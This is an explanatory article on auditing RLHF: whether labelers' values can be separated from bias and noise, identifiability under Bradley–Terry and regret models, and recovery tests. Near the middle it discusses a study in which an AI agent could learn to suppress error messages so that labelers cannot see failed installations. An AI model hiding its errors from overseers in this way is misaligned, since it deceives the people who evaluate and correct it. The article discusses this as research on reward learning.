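# Checking whether human preferences can be identified from biased and noisy feedback

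## What human feedback contains and what the checks test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior instead of a goal that an engineer has written as a formula. Two research groups independently introduced its direct predecessor, preference-based reinforcement learning, in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The method suits goals that are hard to write as a formula. Nobody has an equation for a helpful answer to a medical question, but most people can read two answers and say which they like better.

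Those choices reflect what people value, but they also contain systematic bias and random error. A system that learns from a million of them may learn all three. Developers can test whether a given method can separate them, and most of the tests already exist in other fields, chiefly in psychology's modeling of human behavior.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A developer starts with a language model trained to predict text and fine-tunes it on answers that people wrote. People called labelers then read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many of these judgments to fit a reward model, often a language model whose last layer is changed to output a single score for how much people prefer a response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts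 the fine-tuned language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting behavior, because without it the policy may learn to produce responses that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the old policy's serves as the score, and DPO makes the same assumption about how people choose.

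That assumption is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a labeler picks A, or about 73 of 100 comparisons. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

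People differ in how closely their choices follow the scores. Many versions of the model therefore multiply the gap by a number β, the inverse temperature. With the gap still at 1, a β of 3 raises the probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.95, and a β of 0.2 lowers it to 0.55. At β = 0 the labeler might as well flip a coin. Psychologists use the same quantity to describe how erratically people choose in experiments, and Liu and colleagues report several studies that give each labeler a separate β as a measure of reliability. (In papers on DPO, confusingly, β usually stands for the strength of the penalty on the policy.)

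### Values, bias and noise

A single preference label doesn't show which of several differences between two answers led to the choice. In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added, politely and at some length, that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The labeler preferred the second answer.

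The labeler could have chosen the longer answer, which has the right name, for different reasons, and the recorded label would be the same in each case. The labeler may have wanted the right name, which is the kind of value the developer hopes to learn. Or the longer answer may have looked more careful, in which case the labeler might have preferred it even with the wrong name. That would be a systematic bias, an influence that pushes judgments in a consistent direction, away from what the person would endorse. Or the labeler may have been tired, clicked without much thought, and would have clicked the other answer an hour later. Random variation like this, with the values held fixed, is response noise.

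The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a liking for long answers among the common sources of error in preference data, along with a liking for fluent wrong answers and a drift in labels over time. It also notes that one user may welcome a detailed answer that another finds too wordy. A liking for length can therefore be a value in one person and a bias in another, and somebody has to decide which it is, because the choices alone don't show it.

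The Bradley–Terry formula represents values (the scores) and noise (β), but not bias. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argued in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that most methods of learning from feedback likewise treat people as noisy but unbiased. If the labelers are biased, the bias may end up in the fitted scores, so that length itself raises a score, or it may be treated as noise.

In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) show how bias can be mistaken for noise. They simulated players who chose between two slot machines and had a fixed bias toward the left one. A model without a term for this bias gave poor estimates of the players' β and of how fast they learned. Adding the term greatly improved both estimates, even though the bias itself was not of interest.

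A compromise is to keep the standard formula but let β vary from label to label. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets β using a language model's estimate of how likely it is that bias shaped each label, and reports better reward learning even when the estimates are imperfect. This gives suspect labels less weight, but labels shaped by a bias that the language model misses or shares keep their full weight.

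A more radical worry is that some labels record no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of evidence that people produce answers on the spot, and reports that the inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions.

### Why more labels, and better predictions, are not enough

Collecting more labels, the usual remedy for unreliable ones, reduces the effect of noise but doesn't remove a bias that many labelers share. When labelers err independently and in no particular direction, their errors increasingly cancel as labels accumulate, and the observed share of choices settles near a stable value.

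*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates how stress among labelers can bias preference estimates. Suppose people in normal conditions would choose the more soothing of two responses with probability 0.50. If labelers produce a fifth of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose that response, the overall probability becomes 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53. With 100 independent labels, the standard error is about 5 points, so the 3-point bias would go unnoticed. With 10,000, the standard error falls to half a point, but the bias is still 3 points.

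Clustering also makes noise harder to average out, though it doesn't change the size of the bias. If judgments within groups of 200 labelers have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labelers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

A three-point shift amounts to a score difference of about 0.12 in the reward model, and policy training can enlarge the effect. Under the idealized formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, the odds of the favored response grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much stress shifts preference labels, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis.

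*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice, in robotics, involving misleading features of the data rather than biased labelers. Standard reward models improved only slightly as the number of comparisons grew, and they soon stopped improving. According to the paper, the extra comparisons reinforced the models' reliance on features that were only correlated with the right choice.

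Testing a reward model on labels kept out of training is a weak test of whether it has learned values. The held-out labels come from the same labelers, with the same biases. If those labelers favor longer answers, a reward model that learns to favor length will predict the held-out labels better.

Held-out accuracy can mislead even when the labelers are unbiased, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) showed in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They used a planted preference, a reward function that the tester fixes in advance so that results can be compared with the truth. Theirs gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to instruction-following. They generated labels from this function and trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on sets of responses that differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. Then they tested each model on new pairs like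 the training pairs and on pairs where the response that was better on one quality tended to be worse on the other.

| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

On the shifted pairs, the last model's advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, was only a little more than half the first model's. The middle column alone shows little effect from the correlation. The setting is plausible, since the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63 in the full dataset behind the experiment.

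Shifted pairs matter because policy training tends to produce them. Training moves the policy toward responses that score well, and these may be unlike any the labelers compared. In the robotics study, accuracy on shifted data had a correlation of 0.92 with the success of the resulting policies across a set of simulated tasks.

### What it means for a preference to be identifiable

These failures raise the question of whether the data contain the answer, which comes before any fitting. A quantity is identifiable under a given labeler model if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. A labeler model is an explicit account of how values, bias and noise together produce a label. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide for biologists, defines identifiability formally as the requirement that different values of the unknown quantities always imply different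 probabilities for the data. If two values imply the same probabilities, no observation can favor one over the other.

In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the first response is preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Comparisons can therefore determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level. This gap is mostly harmless, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change their ranking.

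Other gaps can be closed only by asking a different kind of question. People who like one terse answer may tend to like others, and a developer who wants to serve different users would want to know such patterns. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a standard model of correlated tastes, no number of choices between two options is enough to reveal them, but asking people to pick the best of three is.

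Even score differences are identifiable only under certain conditions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive identifiability from a set of sufficient assumptions, including that no hidden factor influences both the responses a labeler sees and the labeler's preferences. This assumption easily fails when labelers write their own prompts. For example, doctors ask technical questions and like the technical answers they receive, so the reward model may score jargon highly even for readers who would not like it.

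A quantity can also be identifiable in principle but estimated poorly from the available sample. Preston and colleagues call identifiability in principle "structural" and identifiability from the actual sample "practical". The experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following was a practical failure. At a correlation of 0.9 the two qualities still sometimes differ, so unlimited data would separate them, but the actual sample did so poorly. If the correlation had been perfect, no amount of data could have separated them. An auditor needs to know which problem is present, because more data or better-chosen data can fix a practical failure, while a structural one requires a new labeler model or a new kind of feedback.

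The labeler model will never be exactly right, either. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) report a proof that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also give conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Better labeler models are therefore worth having, but a developer cannot assume that a roughly correct one is good enough.

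### The recovery tests and the order of the audit

Cognitive modelers, who explain behavior by fitting equations to people's choices, have long faced the same difficulty. In parameter recovery, they simulate choices from a model with known settings, fit the model to those choices, and compare the estimated settings with the known ones. In model recovery, they simulate choices from each of several rival models, fit every model to every simulated dataset, and count how often the procedure picks the model that produced the data.

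They adopted these habits because fitting software returns an estimate even when the data don't support one, and nobody can check that estimate by observing a participant's mind directly. A bug in the code or an experiment with too few trials can produce a result that looks like a discovery about the mind. Testing recovery on simulated data exposes many of these problems with little effort, before anyone interprets the real results. Wilson and Collins warn that successful recovery is a best case, because real people are more complicated than any model in the comparison.

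To audit human feedback, the auditor first writes down a labeler model and works out what the planned data cannot determine. The auditor also states any assumptions about what counts as a value or an error when behavior cannot settle this. The next step is to fit the model to feedback from simulated labelers with known values, which tests whether the fitting works and whether it can tell rival explanations apart. If it falls short, the auditor collects more informative feedback, such as answers to repeated questions or response times. Finally, the auditor checks the real labels and then tests the whole trained system.

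The parts of this sequence come from separate fields. Identifiability analysis comes from statistics and is widely used in systems biology, the recovery tests come from cognitive modeling, and the experiments with planted preferences come from machine learning. Combining them into one audit of RLHF is a proposal.

No developer's audit covering the full sequence is publicly known. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because a company could have run one privately or reported parts of it in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 companies on their disclosures, suggests how little outsiders can see. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for openness about how a company builds a model, including the instructions it gives to people who produce data and their working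 conditions. None of the index's 100 indicators covers whether a company has tested its reward model against known preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who work outside the companies, have designed an audit for the effects of labelers' stress but not yet carried it out. Their most direct test, whether preferences shift as a labeler's exposure to distressing material builds up, needs records that only the developers hold.

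## Writing down the labeler model and finding what the data cannot determine

The auditor starts on paper, writing the probability of each label as a formula and looking for changes to the parameters that leave every probability the same. Each such change reveals something the labels cannot determine. This ambiguity matters only if parameter values that give the same probabilities could lead to different decisions, so the auditor checks that next.

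The Bradley–Terry model can be given a separate inverse temperature β for each labeler. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this version in an algorithm that estimates each labeler's reliability. The algebra is easiest with the log-odds, log[P(A over B) / P(B over A)], which equal β[r(A) − r(B)] in this model. Each value of the log-odds corresponds to exactly one probability, so any change to β and r that preserves the log-odds also preserves the choice probabilities.

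### Shifting, stretching and reversing the scores

Scores of 102 and 101 give the same choices as 2 and 1 because a constant added to every score cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The constant can differ between prompts, since labelers in RLHF normally compare responses to the same prompt.

The shift doesn't affect policy training either. Under the usual idealized formula, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty on the policy, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding a constant to r multiplies all of these results by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The shift matters only if a developer compares scores from different prompts, for example by discarding every response that scores below 0.

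Multiplying all scores by a positive number c and dividing β by c also leaves every choice probability unchanged. A gap of 1 with β = 2 gives the same log-odds as a gap of 2 with β = 1. The ranking of responses stays the same, but the strength of policy training changes. With λ at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(2), or about 7, while a gap of 2 multiplies them by exp(4), or about 55. A developer who tunes λ by trial and error compensates for the arbitrary scale without having to know it, but a λ copied from another project may make training too strong or too weak.

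Scale also matters when a developer averages scores across people. Suppose Ana prefers A to B with log-odds of 1, and Ben prefers B to A with log-odds of 2. If both have a β of 1, their score gaps are 1 and 2, and the average favors B. If Ben's β is 4, his gap is only 0.5, and the average favors A. Ben may care more than Ana or may choose more consistently, and the developer can't tell which from the comparisons.

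Shejole and colleagues deal with both gaps by convention. After each round of fitting, they shift the scores to average zero, rescale them to a standard size and adjust the β values to match. This picks one of many equivalent solutions, which is enough for ranking. Because all labelers in their model share one set of scores, the comparisons do determine how reliable one labeler is relative to another, but they no longer do so when each person has separate values, as Ana and Ben do.

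The third change reverses the sign of every score and of every labeler's β. The two minus signs cancel, so the model predicts the same choices, but the best response is now ranked worst. The reversal is possible in models like that of Shejole and colleagues, where β can run from 1 for an ideal labeler down to −1 for one who deliberately picks the worse response. Centering and rescaling the scores still allow the reversal. Requiring β to be positive rules it out, and so does assuming that most labelers choose what they prefer. Few people would object to the second assumption, but it doesn't come from the data. The reversal is the simplest case of a general result that what people value and how rationally they pursue it cannot both be determined from behavior alone.

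Richer models of noise still have the problem of scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model in which each response's appeal varies around its own mean, with its own standard deviation. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every choice unchanged.

Their remedy adds absolute judgments to the comparisons by asking labelers whether a response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. The two clearance rates give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. If the bars are at 0 and 1, a response that clears them 84% and 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that clears them 69% and 50% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

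In the experiments on real datasets, other reward models and language-model judges supplied these judgments, so the scale came from those systems and not from people. If people made the judgments instead, Ana and Ben might not mean the same thing by "good", and a labeler who favors long answers in comparisons might also be quicker to call a long answer good.

### When a bias gives the same choices as a value

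The model so far has no term for bias. Adding one creates a more serious gap. Suppose a labeler's choices depend on accuracy and length:

log-odds = β[accuracy weight × accuracy difference + (length weight + length bias) × length difference]

The two weights represent the labeler's values, and the length bias is an added preference for long answers that the labeler would not endorse.

Two labelers both have a β of 2 and an accuracy weight of 1. The first has a length weight of 0.1 and a length bias of 0.4, and the second has a length weight of 0.5 and no bias. The length weight and bias add up to 0.5 for both, so they make every choice with the same probability. If two replies are equally accurate and one is a unit longer, the log-odds of choosing the longer reply are 2 × 0.5 = 1, and both labelers choose it 73% of the time.

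In each pair below, one reply is one unit longer than the other. The last two columns show how much better the longer reply is by the labeler's own values, leaving out the bias.

| Accuracy of longer reply minus shorter | Both labelers choose longer reply | Value difference: weight 0.1, bias 0.4 | Value difference: weight 0.5, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 95% | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| 0 | 73% | +0.1 | +0.5 |
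| −0.3 | 60% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| −0.7 | 40% | −0.6 | −0.2 |

When the longer reply is less accurate by 0.3, both labelers still choose it 60% of the time. The extra length is worth the loss of accuracy to the unbiased labeler, but the biased labeler would be better off with the shorter reply. A reward model trained on either labeler's labels will score the longer reply higher.

More comparisons can't help because the choices determine only two quantities, and the model has four unknowns. The first quantity is how strongly the log-odds respond to accuracy, which is β × accuracy weight = 2. The second is how strongly they respond to length, which is β × (length weight + length bias) = 1. Setting the accuracy weight to 1 fixes the scale and gives β = 2. The length weight and length bias must then sum to 0.5, but the data cannot determine how much each contributes. Even a length weight of −0.2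 with a bias of 0.7 fits, which would describe someone who values brevity.

Recruiting labelers with different biases does not fully separate bias from values. Suppose all labelers have the same values but each has a separate length bias. Their comparisons determine how much the biases differ. But raising the weight that the shared values give to length by 0.1 and lowering every labeler's bias by 0.1 leaves all the choices unchanged, so the comparisons cannot distinguish the part of the bias that all labelers share from a value. Separating the two requires something from outside these comparisons, such as an assumption about how much of a liking for length counts as a value, or another kind of feedback that the bias affects less.

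*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general form of this problem. If a bias adds a fixed bonus to each response, such as a bonus for a familiar format, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the biased choices perfectly. Each fitted score is then β times the value of the response plus the bonus. A good fit is therefore no evidence against such a bias.

A more flexible bias term makes the values harder to identify. Xing proves that if the bias can take any size for each pair of responses, every possible set of values fits the data. For any choice of values, one can set each pair's bias to reproduce the observed log-odds. A developer can learn about values from a labeler model only if the model restricts the form of the bias, and the auditor has to defend that restriction.

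### Close in value, or hard to tell apart

Noise causes a similar problem when it varies from pair to pair. In Xing's model, β stands for the attention that a comparison receives, and it is small when the important difference is hard to notice. A value gap of 0.1 with β = 2 gives log-odds of 0.2, and so does a gap of 1 with β = 0.2, so in both cases labelers choose the better response 55% of the time. The first pair is nearly a tie, while the second could be a sound answer beside a fluent one with a subtle but serious mistake. The labels determine only the product of attention and value gap, so both pairs look like near-ties under the standard model.

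Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority of labelers picks the better response in every pair. Xing gives an example with responses A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. A's advantages are hard to see, so labelers prefer it to B and to C only 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4). B's advantage over C is obvious, so labelers choose B 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). The Bradley–Terry model can't match all three percentages with one set of scores, and its best fit ranks B above A because B beats C so often.

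Unlike a fixed bonus, this kind of distortion can be detected from the choices. If one set of scores explains the choices, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. In the example they add up to 2.4, but the observed log-odds for A over C are 0.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. The mismatches were small but larger than expected by chance (p = 0.008). Pooling votes from people with different tastes, or on different prompts, could also produce them, so the result rules out a single set of scores but doesn't show that attention is the reason.

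### Rewards spread over many steps

Reinforcement learning often involves behavior with many steps, such as a robot crossing a room. Each step then has its own reward, and people compare whole sequences of steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which reward functions these comparisons cannot distinguish. Its theorems assume unlimited data, a known β, and labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a sequence's total reward as its score.

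Comparisons of complete sequences determine each sequence's total reward, up to a constant added to all the totals. This is because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference between totals (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *When Your AIs Deceive You*).

The comparisons don't determine how a sequence's total reward is divided among its steps. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for going from the middle of a room to its charger and nothing for any other step. If we add 10 to the reward for entering the middle and subtract 10 from the reward for leaving it, every route from the door to the charger, or to anywhere else outside the middle, has the same total as before. More generally, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a complete sequence, the added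 terms cancel except for the starting state's. If Φ is the same for every starting state, all totals shift equally and the choices stay the same.

Skalse and colleagues also define a gap as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. Moving reward between steps in this way is harmless when the purpose is to find the best policy in the same environment, because the totals determine which policy is best. Comparisons also do not determine the reward for steps that nobody can reach in the training environment. This gap becomes harmful if the developer later uses the reward function somewhere those steps are possible.

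One of their results is that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. A labeler who never errs reveals only the order of the totals. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the frequency of errors also shows how far apart the totals are.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why the distances matter. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is the better choice only with the larger prize. A labeler who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, with either prize, so these labels can't show which action is better.

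A noisy labeler with a β of 0.1 would choose the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time if the prize is 11 and 71% of the time if it is 9. A developer who knew β and had enough labels could tell the two prizes apart. With a β of 1, this would still be possible in theory but hardly in practice, because the labeler would choose the safe outcome over the win only about once in 60,000 comparisons for the larger prize and once in 8,100 for the smaller.

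Skalse and colleagues caution that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people's errors don't follow the assumed formula, the fitted gaps between totals may be wrong even where the order is right. An alternative is to ask people to compare gambles instead of outcomes. In theory, their answers determine the relative sizes of the gaps without relying on their mistakes.

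All these results assume that labelers see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues drop that assumption. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed anything, so the labeler's choices depend only on the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely the labeler thinks each one is. If the labeler thinks they are equally likely, values of 4 and 4 produce the same choices as values of 8 and 0. A policy trained on a reward function that assigns the 8 to suppressing messages would learn to hide errors.

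This gap remains even if the developer knows exactly what labelers see and believe. Lang and colleagues prove that a change to the totals belongs to the gap exactly when some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under the labeler's beliefs, whatever the labeler sees. In another of their examples, the agent chooses how detailed a log to keep. No such change exists there, so comparisons determine the totals up to a constant. The auditor therefore has to do the calculation for each system.

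### Judging rewards or judging decisions

People may not judge a sequence by its total reward. Knox and colleagues describe two short clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds toward a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and in the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has incurred no penalty so far, so a model based on summed reward, which they call partial return, predicts that people will prefer the first clip, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

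Their alternative is regret, which measures how far behavior falls short of the best available. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that anyone could expect to earn from state s onward. In an environment without chance events,

regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

The clip that ends just before a crash has high regret because its end state is so bad. The probability that the labeler prefers one clip to another is again a logistic function, but of the difference in regret, and the labeler is more likely to prefer the clip with lower regret. When chance plays a role, regret measures how much worse each action is on average than the best one available, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

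Knox and colleagues prove that if labelers follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips of a given length determine which policies are best. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips reveal the optimal actions in every state. The result holds with or without noise. But it requires that labelers already recognize optimal behavior, which is a strong assumption for tasks where people need an AI system's help.

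They also prove that the summed-reward model lacks this guarantee, and one of their counterexamples is a small maze. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of any two clips of equal length by the same amount, so every preference stays the same. But each step now gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is to never reach the goal. Adding a constant was harmless when each response had a single score, but here it changes the task because the agent can choose how many steps to take.

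This is consistent with the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, whose strongest result assumes labelers can compare fragments of different lengths, including a single step with an empty fragment. Such comparisons would reveal the added constant. What the data leave undetermined can therefore depend on which pairs people see, even under the same labeler model.

In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested the summed-reward and regret models on people. They taught participants a delivery game with a known reward function and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means it gave the actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. It also led to near-optimal policies more often when data were scarce, though both models did well with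 enough data. The evidence comes from one simple game without chance events, and even the regret model left most of the variation in choices unexplained.

*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between these two, in which labelers need to understand only how the policy they are judging behaves, not what the best policy would do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead tests ways to get labelers to follow a chosen model. Showing people the regret or summed reward of each clip, or training them to apply one of the models, made their choices follow the corresponding model closely. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. When trained participants moved to a new task, they stopped following one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. Instructions can change how people turn the same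 values into choices, so the auditor should record the instructions as part of the labeler model.

The two models are equivalent for ordinary chatbot feedback. Both replies start from the same prompt, and the episode ends when the reply does, so the terms for the start and end states drop out of the comparison, leaving only the reward for the reply. The models differ again when labelers judge part of a longer task. A labeler who watches the first hour of an AI agent's work on a program might judge it by the features finished so far or by the soundness of the decisions behind them. These criteria would favor different agents if one had rushed ahead on a bad design.

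## Choosing the assumptions that behavior cannot supply

Every labeler model so far has fixed in advance how values turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without any such assumptions, an auditor cannot infer both what people value and how they choose from their labels, even if the auditor knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

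### Any values can fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), made up of a planner and a reward function. The reward function R represents what the person values by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the person's policy, π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behavior if p(R) = π.

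Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given, so that p(R) = π for every R. Someone who plays the piano every evening may love music, or may hate it and have a planner that makes them play anyway.

Knowing how an agent produces its behavior doesn't necessarily reveal its preferences. The forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. The agent might value the first button, and the switch overrides that preference. It might value the second, and the switch lets it act on that preference. Or the switch might change what it values. All three interpretations fit the agent's complete program.

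Asking more varied questions can close many of the gaps described earlier, but not this one, because π already covers every situation. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with π.

They single out three "degenerate" pairs that anyone can build from the policy alone. For a labeler who chooses response A over response B, the pairs look like this:

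| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Effect of training on this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: chooses A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | None, because all responses score the same |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | The system copies the labeler's choices, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | The system favors what the labeler rejects |

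The greedy pair is uncomfortably close to ordinary practice, because a developer who treats labelers as noisy but unbiased also counts every consistent tendency in their choices as something the labelers value.

### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

These pairs look contrived, and scientists often prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They show that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

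Given a program that produces the simplest compatible pair, a few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy. A few more can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs only a reward function that assigns 1 to an action that matches the policy and 0 to any other. The program for each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the program for the simplest pair by at most a small, fixed amount.

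Simplicity also does little to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behavior unchanged, as with the reversed scores and β values earlier, and adds only two minus signs to the program.

The argument depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes pages to write, choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer. Switching languages changes complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages, including ordinary programming languages, that can express steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign in a short program.

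Even among those languages, small differences in length can matter. A standard way to favor simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so an explanation that is 10 bits shorter than another is favored by about 1,000 to 1. But a difference that small may come from an accident of the language, such as whether its command for finding a maximum is shorter than its command for finding a minimum, and an AI system's view of human values should not depend on that. According to a proof sketch in their appendix, counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem, though the sketch needs an extra assumption for two of the three pairs.

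Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but offer this only as a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias, which includes explaining why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as irrational. Cultures differ on this, and the same person may give different answers at different times.

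This part is less convincing. Human behavior is complex, so a complex pair could still be its simplest explanation. The argument may also count against preferring simplicity in physics, where that preference seems to work well, because one could split the history of the universe into an empty beginning and a set of laws that list every event. However, a strange split does less harm to someone who only wants to predict what happens than to a developer who trains a system on the reward half, because that system will pursue the wrong thing.

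Whether or not the conjecture is true, the auditor needs assumptions about what counts as a value or an error, which they cannot infer from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People make them constantly, and often agree about when a friend is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

Asking labelers what they value doesn't remove the need for an assumption. A statement like "I only picked it because it looked thorough" is itself more behavior to interpret. It helps separate bias from value only if the auditor assumes that people's considered statements are a better guide to their values than their quick choices. That assumption is often sensible, but the auditor can't confirm it from the labels.

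### Assumptions that researchers have tried

One approach is to allow only a short list of biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allowed random noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Some of the paper's simulated agents foresaw that their preferences would reverse like this, and others did not. The algorithm used an agent's route around a small map of restaurants to calculate the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases.

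In one test, the agent ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, reaching the cafe by a long route that avoided passing the donuts. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a 95% interval of 47% to 61%, which includes an equal split.

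The comparison also used other people's guesses, since nobody knew the "true" preference of an invented diner. At best, it shows that the algorithm makes normative assumptions similar to most people's. One is that someone's preference from a distance is the real one, so giving in to a donut is a mistake and not a change of mind.

A short list may still leave too many possibilities. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the behavior of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't determine enough about their rewards to identify the best policy. Restricting the possible values as well can help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions made with incomplete information, where the only unknown is how someone trades off two kinds of mistake,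 as when a doctor weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment. In that setting, an observer can sometimes identify the exact tradeoff even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

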